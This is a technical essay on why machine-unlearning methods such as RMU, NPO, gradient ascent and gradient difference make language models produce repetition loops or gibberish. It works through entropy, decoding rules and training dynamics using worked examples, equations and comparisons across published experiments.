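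These conversions start from averages over many prompts, and different distributions can produce the same averages. Zephyr's entropy roughly doubled under RMU, but its maximum probability only fell from 0.621 to 0.542. One token may usually have kept about half the probability while the rest spread into a long tail. Or the probability may have been concentrated on one token for some prompts and spread over many tokens for others. A histogram of entropies across prompts would distinguish these two cases.

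There is also no fixed entropy above which a model is broken. The original Llama's entropy on WMDP prompts was 4.434, higher than that of Zephyr or Yi after RMU. If these entropies are in nats, the four original models had between 6 and 84 effective tokens on these prompts, far more than the roughly 1.2 that Yang and colleagues found in an assistant. Differences in prompt formatting might explain part of the gap.

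### The exception in Yi-34B

On MMLU prompts, RMU raised entropy by less than 0.5 in every model. NPO reduced it in Zephyr and Llama, but raised it in Yi from 1.889 to 5.972. Yi's top-$k$ mass fell from 0.998 to 0.446, so more than half the probability was outside the top $k$ tokens. NPO therefore left Yi with a very flat next-token distribution on unrelated topics, even though its distribution was sharply peaked on the topics it was meant to forget.

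Chen and colleagues describe the changes on unrelated prompts as relatively mild, but that does not fit Yi under NPO. Yi's MMLU accuracy also fell from 72.4% to 41.5%, a far larger loss than in the other models. Heavy general damage could plausibly explain Yi's flat distribution, but one model is not enough to establish that.

When asked why common respiratory viruses kept circulating despite strict epidemic controls, the Yi model unlearned with NPO produced a string of numbered placeholder tokens, nearly all different. These tokens are reserved in the vocabulary and never appear in ordinary text. Judged by its longest run and share of distinct tokens, the answer would pass for high-entropy gibberish. But on WMDP prompts, Yi's maximum first-token probability averaged 0.943. The model may have assigned nearly all the probability to a new placeholder at every step, or its distribution may have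 flattened after the first token. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require measurements at later positions.

### Does unlearning raise or lower entropy?

In October 2026, Xu and colleagues reported that existing unlearning methods "consistently increase entropy on forgotten knowledge". This finding is not directly comparable with the NPO results from Zephyr, Yi and Llama, which it appears to contradict, because the two groups measured very different things.

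Xu and colleagues worked mainly with Llama3-8B-Instruct on RWKU, a benchmark of facts about real people such as Stephen King and Confucius. Their baselines included GA, NPO, SimNPO (a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model), and RULE, which uses reinforcement learning to encourage refusals, but not RMU. They measured entropy at the tokens that express the fact, such as "Portland" in an answer about King's birthplace, whereas Chen and colleagues measured it at the start of the answer.

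The increase reported in most detail is small. Across 300 questions about King, RULE raised entropy by 0.405 nats at knowledge tokens and 0.093 nats at ordinary ones, which multiplies the effective number of candidate tokens by about 1.5 and 1.1 respectively. If knowledge tokens make up about 9% of an answer, as they did in the original model's responses to forget questions, average entropy over the whole answer would rise by only about 0.12 nats.

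Training strength differed as well. NPO lowered the MMLU score of Xu and colleagues' Llama model by half a point, from 63.3% to 62.8%. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the drops were 8.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 10.5 for Zephyr and 30.8 for Yi. Xu and colleagues' GA model had barely forgotten anything. Its score for revealing the target facts fell only from 76.9 to 68.4, while the GA model in Lu and colleagues' experiment garbled every answer. Even if entropy rises consistently in models that mostly still work, we can't infer from that what happens when training goes much further.

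A simple calculation shows how both results could come from the same process. Suppose the model can output only two tokens, the right answer and one rival. When the right answer has a probability of 0.97, the entropy is 0.135 nats. As training lowers that probability to 0.5, the entropy rises to 0.693. If training continues until the probability is 0.001, the entropy falls to 0.008. Whether unlearning appears to raise or lower entropy therefore depends on when it is measured. Real vocabularies contain many more rivals, and neither group tracked entropy over the course of training at both positions, so this explanation is possible but not established.

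Averages may also conceal collapse in individual answers. When Xu and colleagues asked the SimNPO model for the modern province where Confucius was born, it repeated "wisdom" over and over. An average over hundreds of questions can still rise if a few answers collapse this way. The measurement may even miss the collapse within such an answer. Xu and colleagues compared the original and unlearned models at the same positions, which suggests that both received the same text. If so, the unlearned model's prediction at the birthplace would follow a normal sentence rather than repetitions of "wisdom".

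The two sets of measurements do not directly conflict, but "consistently" is too strong a word for existing methods in general. PDU tries to maximize entropy, while *Leak@$k$* (2025) tested a version of NPO with an added term that minimizes it.

To judge how large a rise in entropy would be appropriate, Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 write 50 questions and answers about invented facts, which the original model could not have memorized. The model's average entropy at the knowledge tokens was 3.96 nats for these facts, against 1.42 for 50 real ones. This is equivalent to choosing among about 52 equally likely tokens rather than 4. A model that doesn't know someone's birthplace should spread its probability over many towns, so text can be fluent even with high entropy at that word. RULE's increase of 0.405 nats is about a sixth of the gap between real and invented facts, while a model with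 near-zero entropy has moved away from the invented-fact level.

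## How the decoding rule changes the failure that appears

The PDU model's looping answer, "Paul B B B B", could have come from a flat distribution if the decoding was greedy. To test whether the decoding rule causes a loop, a researcher can generate answers to the same prompts twice, once greedily and once by sampling. Few published evaluations allow this comparison. *Leak@$k$* reports that unlearning benchmarks use greedy decoding almost exclusively, so many of the loops in the literature probably appeared in greedily decoded text.

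### The same weights under two decoding rules

Greedy decoding also produces loops in models that have not undergone unlearning. Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on Wikipedia articles. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each test article and had it write the rest, once with greedy decoding and once with nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%.

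| Text | Tokens that also appear in the previous 16 | Distinct four-token sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 41% | 24% | 2.55 |
| Nucleus sampling | 19% | 85% | 20.66 |
| Human | 17% | 84% | 18.31 |

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would have to choose among at each step. The greedy text was far easier for a larger version of GPT-2 to predict than human writing was, because it repeated itself so much. A researcher who treats low perplexity as a sign of fluency will therefore rate repetition loops as highly fluent.

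Guan and Huang tuned the nucleus cutoff on separate data, which partly explains why the sampled text matches human text so well. But both runs used the same weights, so only the decoding rule can explain the difference between their outputs.

Training data also affects how often loops appear. In another experiment, Guan and Huang trained GPT-2 from scratch on ordinary Wikipedia text, and 60% of its greedy continuations fell into loops. The rate was 96% when each training example was 30 randomly chosen sentences, and 1.7% when they chose the sentences so that any five neighboring sentences shared at most one token. None of these models had gone through unlearning.

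Unrestricted sampling usually gives incoherent text, while greedy decoding often gets stuck in loops, according to 2020 work by Holtzman and colleagues cited in *MIXCE* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023). *MIXCE* reports that researchers do not agree on the cause. One proposed explanation is that softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so each of thousands of unsuitable tokens keeps a small probability. If those probabilities add up to 1% at every step, a 100-token sample has a 63% chance of containing at least one unsuitable token, and every later prediction is then conditioned on that token.

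The original model therefore needs the same two runs with the same settings. If its sampled answers are also garbled, unlearning may not have caused the unlearned model's garbled samples.

### How a flat distribution produces a loop

Consider a model with a vocabulary of 99 tokens that gives "the" a probability of 0.02 and each of the other 98 tokens a probability of 0.01. This distribution has about 98.6 effective tokens out of a possible 99, so it is nearly uniform. Greedy decoding still chooses "the" because it is the most likely token. If adding "the" to the text barely changes the next distribution, greedy decoding chooses it again, and the output becomes "the the the". The size of the lead doesn't matter, so a probability of 0.0101 against 0.0100 would give the same text.

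Sampling makes the size of the lead matter a great deal. If a token has probability $p$ at every step, the chance of drawing it $n$ times in a row is $p^n$. For twenty draws,

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82, \qquad 0.02^{20} \approx 10^{-34}.$$

If a model gives the same token a probability of 0.99 at every step, sampling will repeat that token twenty times in a row in about four out of five samples. If the most likely token has a probability of only 0.02, sampling will essentially never do so. Greedy decoding produces the same loop in both cases because it always picks the most likely token.

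Low-temperature sampling falls between these extremes. The temperature $T$ divides every logit before softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. In the 99-token example, a temperature of 0.2 raises the probability of "the" from 0.02 to 0.25, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.91. At 0.1, the chance of twenty repeats is about 16%, so a loop could easily still appear in a few samples even though the original distribution is very flat. The test is cleanest at a temperature of 1 with no tokens removed, because the samples then come from the same distribution that the entropy describes.

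### How repetition strengthens itself

In the example, the distribution barely changes as the loop continues. In practice, repeated text tends to raise the probability of further repetition, an effect known as self-reinforcement. A loop can therefore begin with a flat distribution and end with a sharply peaked one.

A toy calculation with the same 99 tokens shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose each copy of "the" already in the text doubles the odds that the next token is "the", where the odds are the probability of "the" divided by the total probability of all other tokens. The doubling is invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

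| Copies already in the text | Probability of "the" | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 98.6 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 77 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| 13 | 0.99 | 1.07 |

Greedy decoding is certain to enter this loop, since "the" is the most likely token from the start. With sampling, the chance that every draw after the first "the" is also "the" is about 1 in 87,000, because the early repeats are unlikely. Sampling can enter a loop more easily in real text, where a word can become more likely without appearing twice in a row. Still, the calculation shows why self-reinforcement would produce many more loops in greedy text than in sampled text.

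Guan and Huang's training runs suggest why language models might behave this way. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 sequences and checked whether its top prediction was a token already present in the text. Early in training, this was true at about 90% of positions, even when people had written the preceding text. The model only gradually learned to predict new tokens where they belonged. They conclude that simple repetition is among the first patterns a language model learns. A badly damaged model might revert to it, but Guan and Huang did not study unlearned models or measure how much each repeat raises the probability of the next.

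*Leak@$k$* gives an example of a related effect. Sampling produced "1", the first token of a sensitive answer that greedy decoding had avoided. The model then predicted the tokens that followed, such as "3" and "years", with much higher confidence. This was recall of an answer, not repetition, but it shows how a single token can sharpen the predictions after it.

Because repetition reinforces itself, sampling from the start of an answer may not show how the model behaves inside a loop. A researcher can test this behavior directly by giving the model its own looping text and sampling from there. If the repeated token still has a probability of 0.02, the sample will almost always leave the loop immediately. If its probability has risen to 0.994, the unrounded value in the last row, the loop will continue for well over a hundred tokens on average.

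### Comparing greedy and sampled answers

Greedy and sampled answers together show much more about the distribution than either does alone. The table applies when the temperature is 1 and each question is sampled several times.

| Next-token distribution | Greedy text | Sampled text |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, with the same token slightly ahead at every step | Repetition loop | Unrelated tokens, different in each sample |
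| Flat, with a different token ahead at each step | Varied junk | Unrelated tokens, different in each sample |
| Peaked on the same token at every step | Repetition loop | The same loop in most samples |
| Peaked on a new token at each step | Varied junk | Nearly the same junk in most samples |
| Flat at first, then peaked through self-reinforcement | Repetition loop, perhaps after some varied junk | Unrelated tokens, sometimes ending in a loop |

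A model can write varied junk even when it gives each token it writes a probability near 1, and this case is the most likely to mislead a reader. The model might give "lamp" a probability of 0.99, then give "seven" the same probability after "lamp", and "of" the same after "seven". The output looks like high-entropy gibberish, but the entropy is close to zero at every step. A second sample from the same prompt would reveal this, because it would probably be identical to the first.

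The amount of agreement between samples can even stand in for a direct measurement when nobody has access to the probabilities. The chance that two samples begin with the same token is

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

If one token has a probability of 0.99, $C$ is at least 0.98. In the flat 99-token example, $C$ is 0.01. With twenty samples per question, counting matching first tokens would distinguish these two cases.

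Yi-34B after NPO is a good candidate for this test because it produces strings of placeholder tokens. Chen and colleagues print one such string in answer to the WMDP question about respiratory viruses and a similar one in answer to a harmless MMLU question about public health. Yi's average maximum probability on WMDP prompts was 0.943, so two samples should begin with the same token at least 89% of the time. On MMLU prompts the average was 0.291, and $C$ cannot exceed the maximum probability, so two samples should agree on the first token at most 29% of the time. The placeholders could therefore be near-certain junk on WMDP prompts and high-entropy gibberish on MMLU prompts. These bounds apply only to the first token and describe averages over many prompts, so they don't show which kind either printed answer was.

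*Leak@$k$* shows greedy and sampled answers side by side, although it selects the samples for a different purpose. One question, from a benchmark of news articles, asks which number will replace 666 on a Polish bus route to the town of Hel. A model unlearned with NPO began its answer with "Tod The first new debris has been found" under greedy decoding. Of 64 samples drawn at a temperature of 0.2, the one that revealed the most began with the correct answer, "669".

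Unless the draw was lucky, that sample shows that the model had not collapsed onto its greedy answer and that it gave substantial probability to an alternative that greedy decoding would have missed. At a temperature of 0.2, a token will turn up about once in 64 draws only if its original probability is at least roughly 0.43 times that of the most likely token, since $0.43^5 \approx 1/64$. The sample is weaker evidence that the model remembered the number. A model retrained without the article also produced 669 in its most revealing sample, perhaps because 669 is an easy guess for a replacement for 666.

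Picking the most revealing of 64 samples is sensible when one leak is enough to cause harm. But it is a poor way to find out what sampled text usually looks like, because it favors readable answers, which are the most likely to contain the fact. Diagnosing garbled text requires samples chosen at random.

### The Yi-34B answer that ends in "Answer"

Chen and colleagues applied RMU unlearning to Yi-34B, then asked it a WMDP question about plague. The answer began "The on; Hypothetical, on answer" and continued with fragments such as "What does it does". The printed text ends with "Answer Answer Answer Answer" followed by dots.

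Counted the same way as the other garbled answers, the first 17 tokens contain 14 different ones, a share of 0.82, and the last four are identical. From the text alone, the model appears to have moved from a senseless string of words into a loop. Many of the words in the senseless part came from the prompt. "Hypothetical" and "What" appear in the question, "H" and "hyp" look like pieces of "hypothetical", and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The model was apparently copying from its input before it began repeating one word, which fits the bias toward repetition that Guan and Huang found in undertrained models.

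Several distributions could have produced this text. If Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding, the distribution could have been flat throughout. The most likely token would have changed from step to step at first, until "Answer" became slightly more likely than the others and stayed that way. Self-reinforcement could instead have made "Answer" nearly certain by the end, in which case the loop would probably also persist under sampling.

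The decoding settings would help choose between these explanations, but Chen and colleagues do not state them for this answer. They give a temperature of 0.5 for a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, but they may not have used the same setting for Yi. In that test, a classifier could still distinguish the unlearned model's sampled answers from the original model's. This suggests that unlearning leaves traces in sampled text as well, but they did not record whether the answers were loops or gibberish.

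Four repeats are too few to rule out sampling from a moderately flat distribution. Yi's maximum probability after RMU averaged 0.343 on the first token of WMDP answers. If "Answer" kept that probability, four in a row would appear about 1.4% of the time, which is unusual but possible for an example chosen for publication. Twenty in a row would have a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. If the dots stand for a long run, either the decoding was greedy (or close to it) or the distribution had become much more peaked by that point.

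Another measurement suggests that this answer was fairly typical. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of Yi's answers to WMDP questions. Perplexity fell after RMU, which they attribute to "repetitive or vacuous content". Yet the entropy of Yi's first-token distribution on WMDP prompts more than doubled. So the answers tended to start from a high-entropy prediction and then become easy to predict. Either greedy decoding from a flat distribution or self-reinforcement would produce this pattern. Perplexity can't distinguish them because it measures how predictable the text was to GPT-2, not the entropy of Yi's predictions as it generated the text.

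RMU did not always produce a clean loop. On the question about respiratory viruses, the same model switched irregularly among "and", "around", dashes and full stops, and no phrase repeated exactly for long. The text could be a sample from a distribution that favored a few tokens, or a greedy answer in which the most likely token kept changing. Dang, Pham and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that RMU lowers a model's confidence in its tokens and so causes wrong or nonsensical answers. Low confidence would allow either kind of text, depending on the decoding rule.

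### Separate checks for loops and gibberish

Reading two versions of every answer is slow, but developers outside unlearning have built automatic checks for both failures. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these checks, which the AI company Zyphra used while training a small reasoning model with reinforcement learning. During this training, the model samples several answers to each problem and is rewarded for correct ones.

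To detect repetition, they compress each answer in chunks, using a method that looks for matches in the preceding 1,024 bytes. If any chunk shrinks to less than 5% of its original size, the answer gets no reward, even if its final result is correct. Compression can catch loops of whole sentences, which measuring the longest run of a single token would miss. To detect gibberish, they track the share of tokens whose IDs fall in the top 10% of the tokenizer's range, where they expect to find unusual or rarely used tokens. This second check raises a warning but does not affect the reward.

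Both checks use only the text, but the repetition check is more informative because the answers are sampled. Sampling from a distribution that stayed flat is unlikely to produce a long loop, whereas greedy decoding from an unlearned model could produce one whether the distribution was flat or peaked.

The gibberish check would transfer less well to unlearned models. It might catch Yi's placeholder tokens if their ID numbers were high enough. It would miss most of the senseless text RMU produced, because words such as "on", "does" and "and" are among the most common in English.

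## Why gradient ascent and gradient difference produce repeated tokens

Gradient ascent (GA) garbled every answer in Lu and colleagues' experiment, and their typical example was one word repeated. The GA loss only lowers the probability of the forget-set answers and does not reward repetition, so an explanation of the loops has to start with which tokens gain the lost probability.

### One step of gradient ascent

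At a single position in an answer, the GA loss is $\log p_y$, where $y$ is the token to forget. By the softmax formula, this equals $z_y - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its slope with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_i} = \mathbf{1}[i = y] - p_i,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i = y]$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit against its slope, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

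$$z_y \to z_y - \eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad z_i \to z_i + \eta\, p_i \quad (i \neq y).$$

The target's logit falls by the step size times $1 - p_y$. Every other logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same slope for GA and for gradient difference (GradDiff). *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints it with the opposite sign, which would be ordinary training, but the paper's own definition of the GA loss leads to the version above.

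The unequal rises matter for repetition. For any two rival tokens $i$ and $j$, the gap between their logits changes by $\eta(p_i - p_j)$ at every step, so the logit of the more likely token rises further above the other.

Suppose a model completes "The author was born in" with probabilities of 0.70 for Baku, 0.20 for Lima, 0.08 for Oslo and 0.02 for Kuwait. GA then suppresses Baku with a step size of 1. The first step lowers Baku's logit by 0.30 and raises the logits for Lima, Oslo and Kuwait by 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. Repeating the calculation gives this table.

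| Steps | Baku | Lima | Oslo | Kuwait | Entropy (nats) | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 1.08 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 1.01 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.5 |

Entropy rises as the probabilities of "Baku" and "Lima" become more equal, then falls as "Lima" becomes dominant. The same run therefore shows a flatter distribution after two steps and a collapsed one after five.

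Lima gains more than its proportional share. If Baku's probability had gone to the other cities in proportion to what they had, Lima would have ended with two thirds of the non-Baku total, but it ends with 92%. The ratio of Lima's probability to Oslo's grows from 2.5 to about 14, and Oslo's probability rises at first but ends below where it started.

The flat stage can last much longer when many other tokens have similar probabilities. Suppose Baku starts at 0.70 again, Lima at 0.02, and 28 other cities at 0.01 each. The effective number of tokens rises from 5 to a peak of about 29 after seven steps. After eight steps, Baku has fallen to 0.01, low enough to count as forgotten, and the distribution is still almost flat. But Lima's small lead over the other cities keeps compounding, and its probability passes 0.5 after 26 steps and 0.9 after 30.

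### The squeezing effect

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland named this concentration the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025). When training lowers one token's probability, most of the freed probability goes to whichever other token was already most likely. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), includes this work and attributes the effect to "improperly applied gradient ascent". The thesis covers fine-tuning in general, including direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers and lowers the probability of the one people liked less.

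Ren splits the influence of one training step on another prediction into three factors. Li and colleagues restate the result for unlearning as

$$\Delta \log p(y_o) \approx -\eta\, A\, K\, G.$$

Here $y_o$ is any answer whose probability we want to track. $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the training example's logits, derived above. $K$ measures how similarly the model's weights affect the two predictions. $A$ accounts for softmax.

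The city example keeps $G$ and $A$ but assumes training can change each logit independently. A real model uses the same weights to compute the logits for every prompt and position, so a step that lowers the logit for "Baku" in one answer also changes predictions in other answers, by an amount that depends on $K$. The formula also assumes that steps are small and that $K$ barely changes during training. These assumptions are reasonable for gentle fine-tuning but probably fail when a model is collapsing.

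### Why the push does not fade

The GA loss, $\log p_y$, has no lower bound, since it goes to minus infinity as $p_y$ approaches zero. Halving $p_y$ lowers the loss by 0.69 nats whether $p_y$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from one in a billion to one in two billion, so training does not stop by itself, however much the model has forgotten.

Ordinary training also changes the target's logit by $\eta(1 - p_y)$, but upward. Its updates shrink as $p_y$ approaches 1, while GA's updates grow because GA lowers $p_y$. In the first table, Baku's logit falls by 0.30 in the first step and by 0.92 in the fifth.

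Li and colleagues link GA's collapse to an "inverse likelihood" in its gradient, which is consistent with the push on the logits leveling off. The slope of $\log p_y$ is the slope of $p_y$ divided by $p_y$, which magnifies it. But the slope of $p_y$ with respect to its own logit is $p_y(1 - p_y)$, so the factors of $p_y$ cancel and leave $1 - p_y$. The push on the logits therefore never exceeds the step size.

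A bounded push is enough to do damage because it continues after the forgetting is complete. When Lima has a probability of 0.91 and Oslo 0.06, one more step widens the gap between their logits by about 0.85. Baku's probability is already almost zero by then, so nearly all the visible change is that the model becomes more certain of Lima.

Yin and colleagues ran gradient ascent (GA) for 200 steps on a one-billion-parameter model that had already gone through another unlearning method. Within about ten steps, the prediction loss on retain-set answers rose into the hundreds. In their separate evaluation of GA, model utility on TOFU was 0.000.

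Some evidence suggests that it helps to weaken the push on tokens that are already unlikely. Li and colleagues tested weighted gradient ascent, which does this by multiplying each token's term in the GA loss by a power of that token's current probability. They compared it with GradDiff when removing 10% of TOFU, with a retain term in both methods. On models of one, three and eight billion parameters, the weighted method scored 0.62, 0.66 and 0.70 on a combined measure of model utility and fluency, against 0.56, 0.52 and 0.55 for GradDiff. It also forgot a little less (0.47, 0.42 and 0.41 against 0.49, 0.47 and 0.45, where higher means more forgetting), so gentler training may explain part of the gain. Negative preference optimization also weakens the push, but based on the probability of the whole answer instead of each token.

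### The endless "always"

Li and colleagues give an example of GA's end state. They unlearned 10% of TOFU from Llama 3.2 1B, then asked what the parents of Takashi Nakamura, an invented author, did for a living. Before unlearning, the model answered that his father was a mechanic and his mother a florist. Afterwards it wrote "always" over and over.

By the benchmark's measures, this was perfect forgetting. The probability of the reference answer, the ROUGE overlap, and a version of the truth ratio inverted so that lower is better were all 0.00. None of these scores measures whether the model still writes sentences.

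They used greedy decoding, so the loop alone doesn't show that the model was nearly certain of "always". Their second experiment gives a better view of the probabilities. They used beam search, which keeps several of the likeliest partial answers at each step, to collect a range of answers from the original model. They sorted these by probability into the top 20%, the next 40% and the remaining 40%, then tracked each group during GA training.

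At first, the group that was already most likely gained probability as the forget-set answers lost it, which is the squeezing effect at the level of whole answers. Later in training, the most likely group lost probability too, which Li and colleagues attribute to GA's overly aggressive updates.

The city example predicts the gain but not the later loss, since Lima's probability rises and stays up. The difference may be that the most likely alternatives to an answer are mostly paraphrases of it. "His dad was a mechanic and his mom a florist" contains words that GA is suppressing, and because the weights are shared, its probability falls too. Probabilities sum to one, so if all the tracked answers were losing probability, other answers must have been gaining it. The tracked answers came from a healthy model, so they were unlikely to include a page of "always". The experiment therefore shows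 that sensible answers lost probability, but not which answers gained it.

### Why one token wins at every position

A loop such as "always always always" requires the same token to be the most likely one at almost every position, which the squeezing effect alone does not produce. Applied separately at each position, the effect would promote that position's runner-up. Lima would replace Baku, and "within" might replace "in". The result would be a confident, perhaps clumsy paraphrase with wrong facts.

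Shared weights offer a possible explanation, although what follows is conjecture. A model's last layer computes the logit of token $v$ as $z_v = w_v \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final activation at that position and $w_v$ is a list of weights belonging to the token. One GA step over all the forget-set positions $t$ changes those weights by

$$\Delta w_v = \eta \sum_t \left(p_{v,t} - \mathbf{1}[v = y_t]\right) h_t.$$

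Suppose the activations have a large component $c$ in common. The logit of $v$ then changes at every position, including positions in other answers, by roughly

$$\eta\, \lVert c \rVert^2 \left(\sum_t p_{v,t} - n_v\right),$$

where $n_v$ is the number of times $v$ occurs in the forget-set answers.

By this estimate, a token becomes more likely at every position if the model predicts it more often than it occurs in the answers. For example, suppose "always" occurs five times in a forget set of 20,000 tokens, and the model at some stage gives it an average probability of 0.001. The predicted total is 20 and the actual count is 5, so the difference of 15 raises "always" at every position. Its average probability then increases, which makes the next rise larger. Words that are common in the forget set, such as "the", get pushed down. The repeated token should therefore be a fairly plausible word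 that the forget-set answers seldom use. "Always" seems a reasonable candidate, but one word is too little evidence to test the estimate.

Training also changes the inner layers, and self-reinforcement during decoding could turn a slight lead for "always" into a large one.

To help separate these causes, a researcher could feed the damaged model the correct answer one token at a time and record its top prediction at each position. If "always" is the top prediction at nearly every position, the weights make it likely regardless of the text. If it is the top prediction only after it has already been repeated, decoding causes most of the loop.

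### What the retain term holds in place

GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set. At each position in a retain-set answer, this raises the correct token's logit by $\eta(1 - p_y)$ and lowers every other token's logit by $\eta\, p_i$. These changes are close to zero while the model predicts the retain set well, and they grow as its predictions get worse. If "always" becomes more likely everywhere and starts to spoil answers about other authors, the retain term makes it less likely in those answers.

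The retain term affects outputs on forget-set prompts only through shared weights. It can preserve what the forget and retain sets have in common, such as the phrase "writes in the genre of", but it does not specify what should replace "Historical Fiction" for a forgotten author. The GA term still lowers the probability of that original answer at full strength.

Yin and colleagues tried to measure where this balance settles. Their main interest is in how easily a little retraining restores forgotten answers, but their measurements bear directly on the shape of the distribution. For each forget-set answer, they fed the model the reference text and found the position where its entropy was highest. There they computed the margin

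$$m = \ln p_y - \ln \max_{v \neq y} p_v,$$

which compares the correct token with its strongest rival. A margin of zero means that the two are equally likely, and a negative one means that the rival is ahead.

Researchers tested fourteen unlearning methods, not including plain gradient ascent, on three sizes of Llama 3 model. Unlearning reduced the correct token's average margin, but in 41 of the 42 combinations the margin stayed above that of the retain model, a copy trained without the forget set. They call this pattern the margin cliff.

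Yin and colleagues explain this by saying that the retain term keeps the odds of the correct tokens above some floor. The floor should be higher when the forget and retain sets overlap more, and 44% of the distinct two-word sequences in TOFU's forget set also appear in its retain set. With no overlap, the retain term would have no effect on forget-set prompts, and there would be no floor. They assume the floor exists for GradDiff because they have not derived one for a forget loss whose gradient doesn't fade. The exception among the 42 combinations was GradDiff on the largest model, which scored at most 0.09 ROUGE on questions about real authors and world facts.

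The margin alone does not distinguish a flat distribution from a peaked one, since the correct token can be less likely than a rival with 90% of the probability or one with 2%. Yin and colleagues also report the average log-odds of the correct token, $\ln \frac{p_y}{1 - p_y}$. Subtracting the average margin from this gives the average logarithm of the most likely rival's share of the probability not on the correct token. The shares below are the exponentials of these averages, which makes them geometric means.

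| Model size | Margin, GradDiff | Margin, retain model | Strongest rival's share, GradDiff | Strongest rival's share, retain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −2.33 | −4.01 | 24% | 18% |
| 3 billion | −1.55 | −4.17 | 28% | 21% |
| 8 billion | −5.42 | −4.93 | 41% | 29% |

The paper's text gives a range of 2% to 11% for this share on the smallest model, which doesn't match its own table for GradDiff or several other methods. If the table is right, GradDiff's distribution was somewhat more concentrated on one rival token than the retain model's at every size, and most concentrated in the model that had lost its general abilities. The direction is consistent with the squeezing effect, but the concentration is far from a collapse, at least at these positions. They were chosen as the most uncertain in each answer, so the distribution could be much more peaked at the others.

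### The disagreement over GradDiff

GradDiff produced no gibberish in Lu and colleagues' TOFU experiment. But *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, October 2026) reported that it failed on every prompt in two tests of 500 harmless exam questions. One test replaced an answer option with a term related to the material the model was meant to forget, such as "SARS-CoV-2" in a question about scar tissue. The other put a whole question from WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, before the harmless one.

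The models generated up to 32 tokens with greedy decoding. Ling and colleagues counted an answer as degenerate if it was empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. On both tests, 100% of answers from GA and GradDiff were degenerate, compared with 0% from the original model, so the rule did not simply penalize brief answers. Because the rule counts both loops and blanks, the rate doesn't show how many answers were loops.

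| | TOFU experiment | WMDP experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Forget data | 400 question-and-answer pairs about invented authors | Biology and cybersecurity documents |
| Retain data | Pairs about the other invented authors | WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles |
| Test prompts | Questions from the forget set | Harmless questions with forget-related material |
| Garbled answers under GradDiff | 0% | 100% |

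The retain data may be the most important difference. TOFU's retain set uses the same question format as its forget set and many of the same phrases, so ordinary training on it gives the model practice at answering similar questions. WikiText contains articles rather than answers to questions. A model's replies to exam questions could become incoherent while it still predicted Wikipedia text well, and the retain loss would rise little.

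GradDiff's results are consistent with this. On Zephyr-7B, it scored 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 58.1% for the original model and 27.0% for GA. Yet in the open-ended test with the altered answer options, the average log-probability of the full correct answer was −673 under GradDiff, compared with −436 under GA and −3.5 for the original model. Multiple-choice scoring uses only the relative probabilities of the four answer letters, and their order can survive even when nearly all the probability has moved to other tokens.

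The context in the prompt probably mattered too. On BLUR, a benchmark that mixes forget and retain questions, Ling and colleagues measured how much of the original model's wording each unlearned model reproduced. GradDiff's overlap was 0.33 on retain questions alone and 0.02 when the query also contained a forget question. The original model also changed its wording when the questions were combined, but its overlap with its own earlier answers was still 0.24.

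Training strength is another likely cause. Ling and colleagues compared the methods at a similar level of forgetting, where GradDiff's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was 27.6%, close to guessing. Lu and colleagues trained only briefly and searched over learning rates, which favors settings that leave a model usable. The schedule also matters. In Peleg and colleagues' experiments, GradDiff's gibberish rate was more than 50 percentage points higher when they removed topics in sequence instead of together.

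These results cast doubt on Yin and colleagues' claim that further training with the same loss would not change the margin. They argue that the balance between the forget and retain terms determines the margin. If GradDiff has no guaranteed floor, longer training may do more damage.

Results also vary between runs. Over ten random seeds, the standard deviation of GradDiff's MMLU accuracy on Zephyr was 7.3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for representation misdirection. In Li and colleagues' TOFU results, GradDiff's lowest combined score when removing 10% of the data was 0.52. This score is the harmonic mean of model utility and fluency, so fluency must have been at least 0.35, and these models were evidently not writing gibberish all the time.

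Together, the results suggest that GradDiff can prevent loops on prompts that resemble its retain data, as long as training stops early enough. Confirming this would require repeating the WMDP experiment, changing only the retain data to question-and-answer form.

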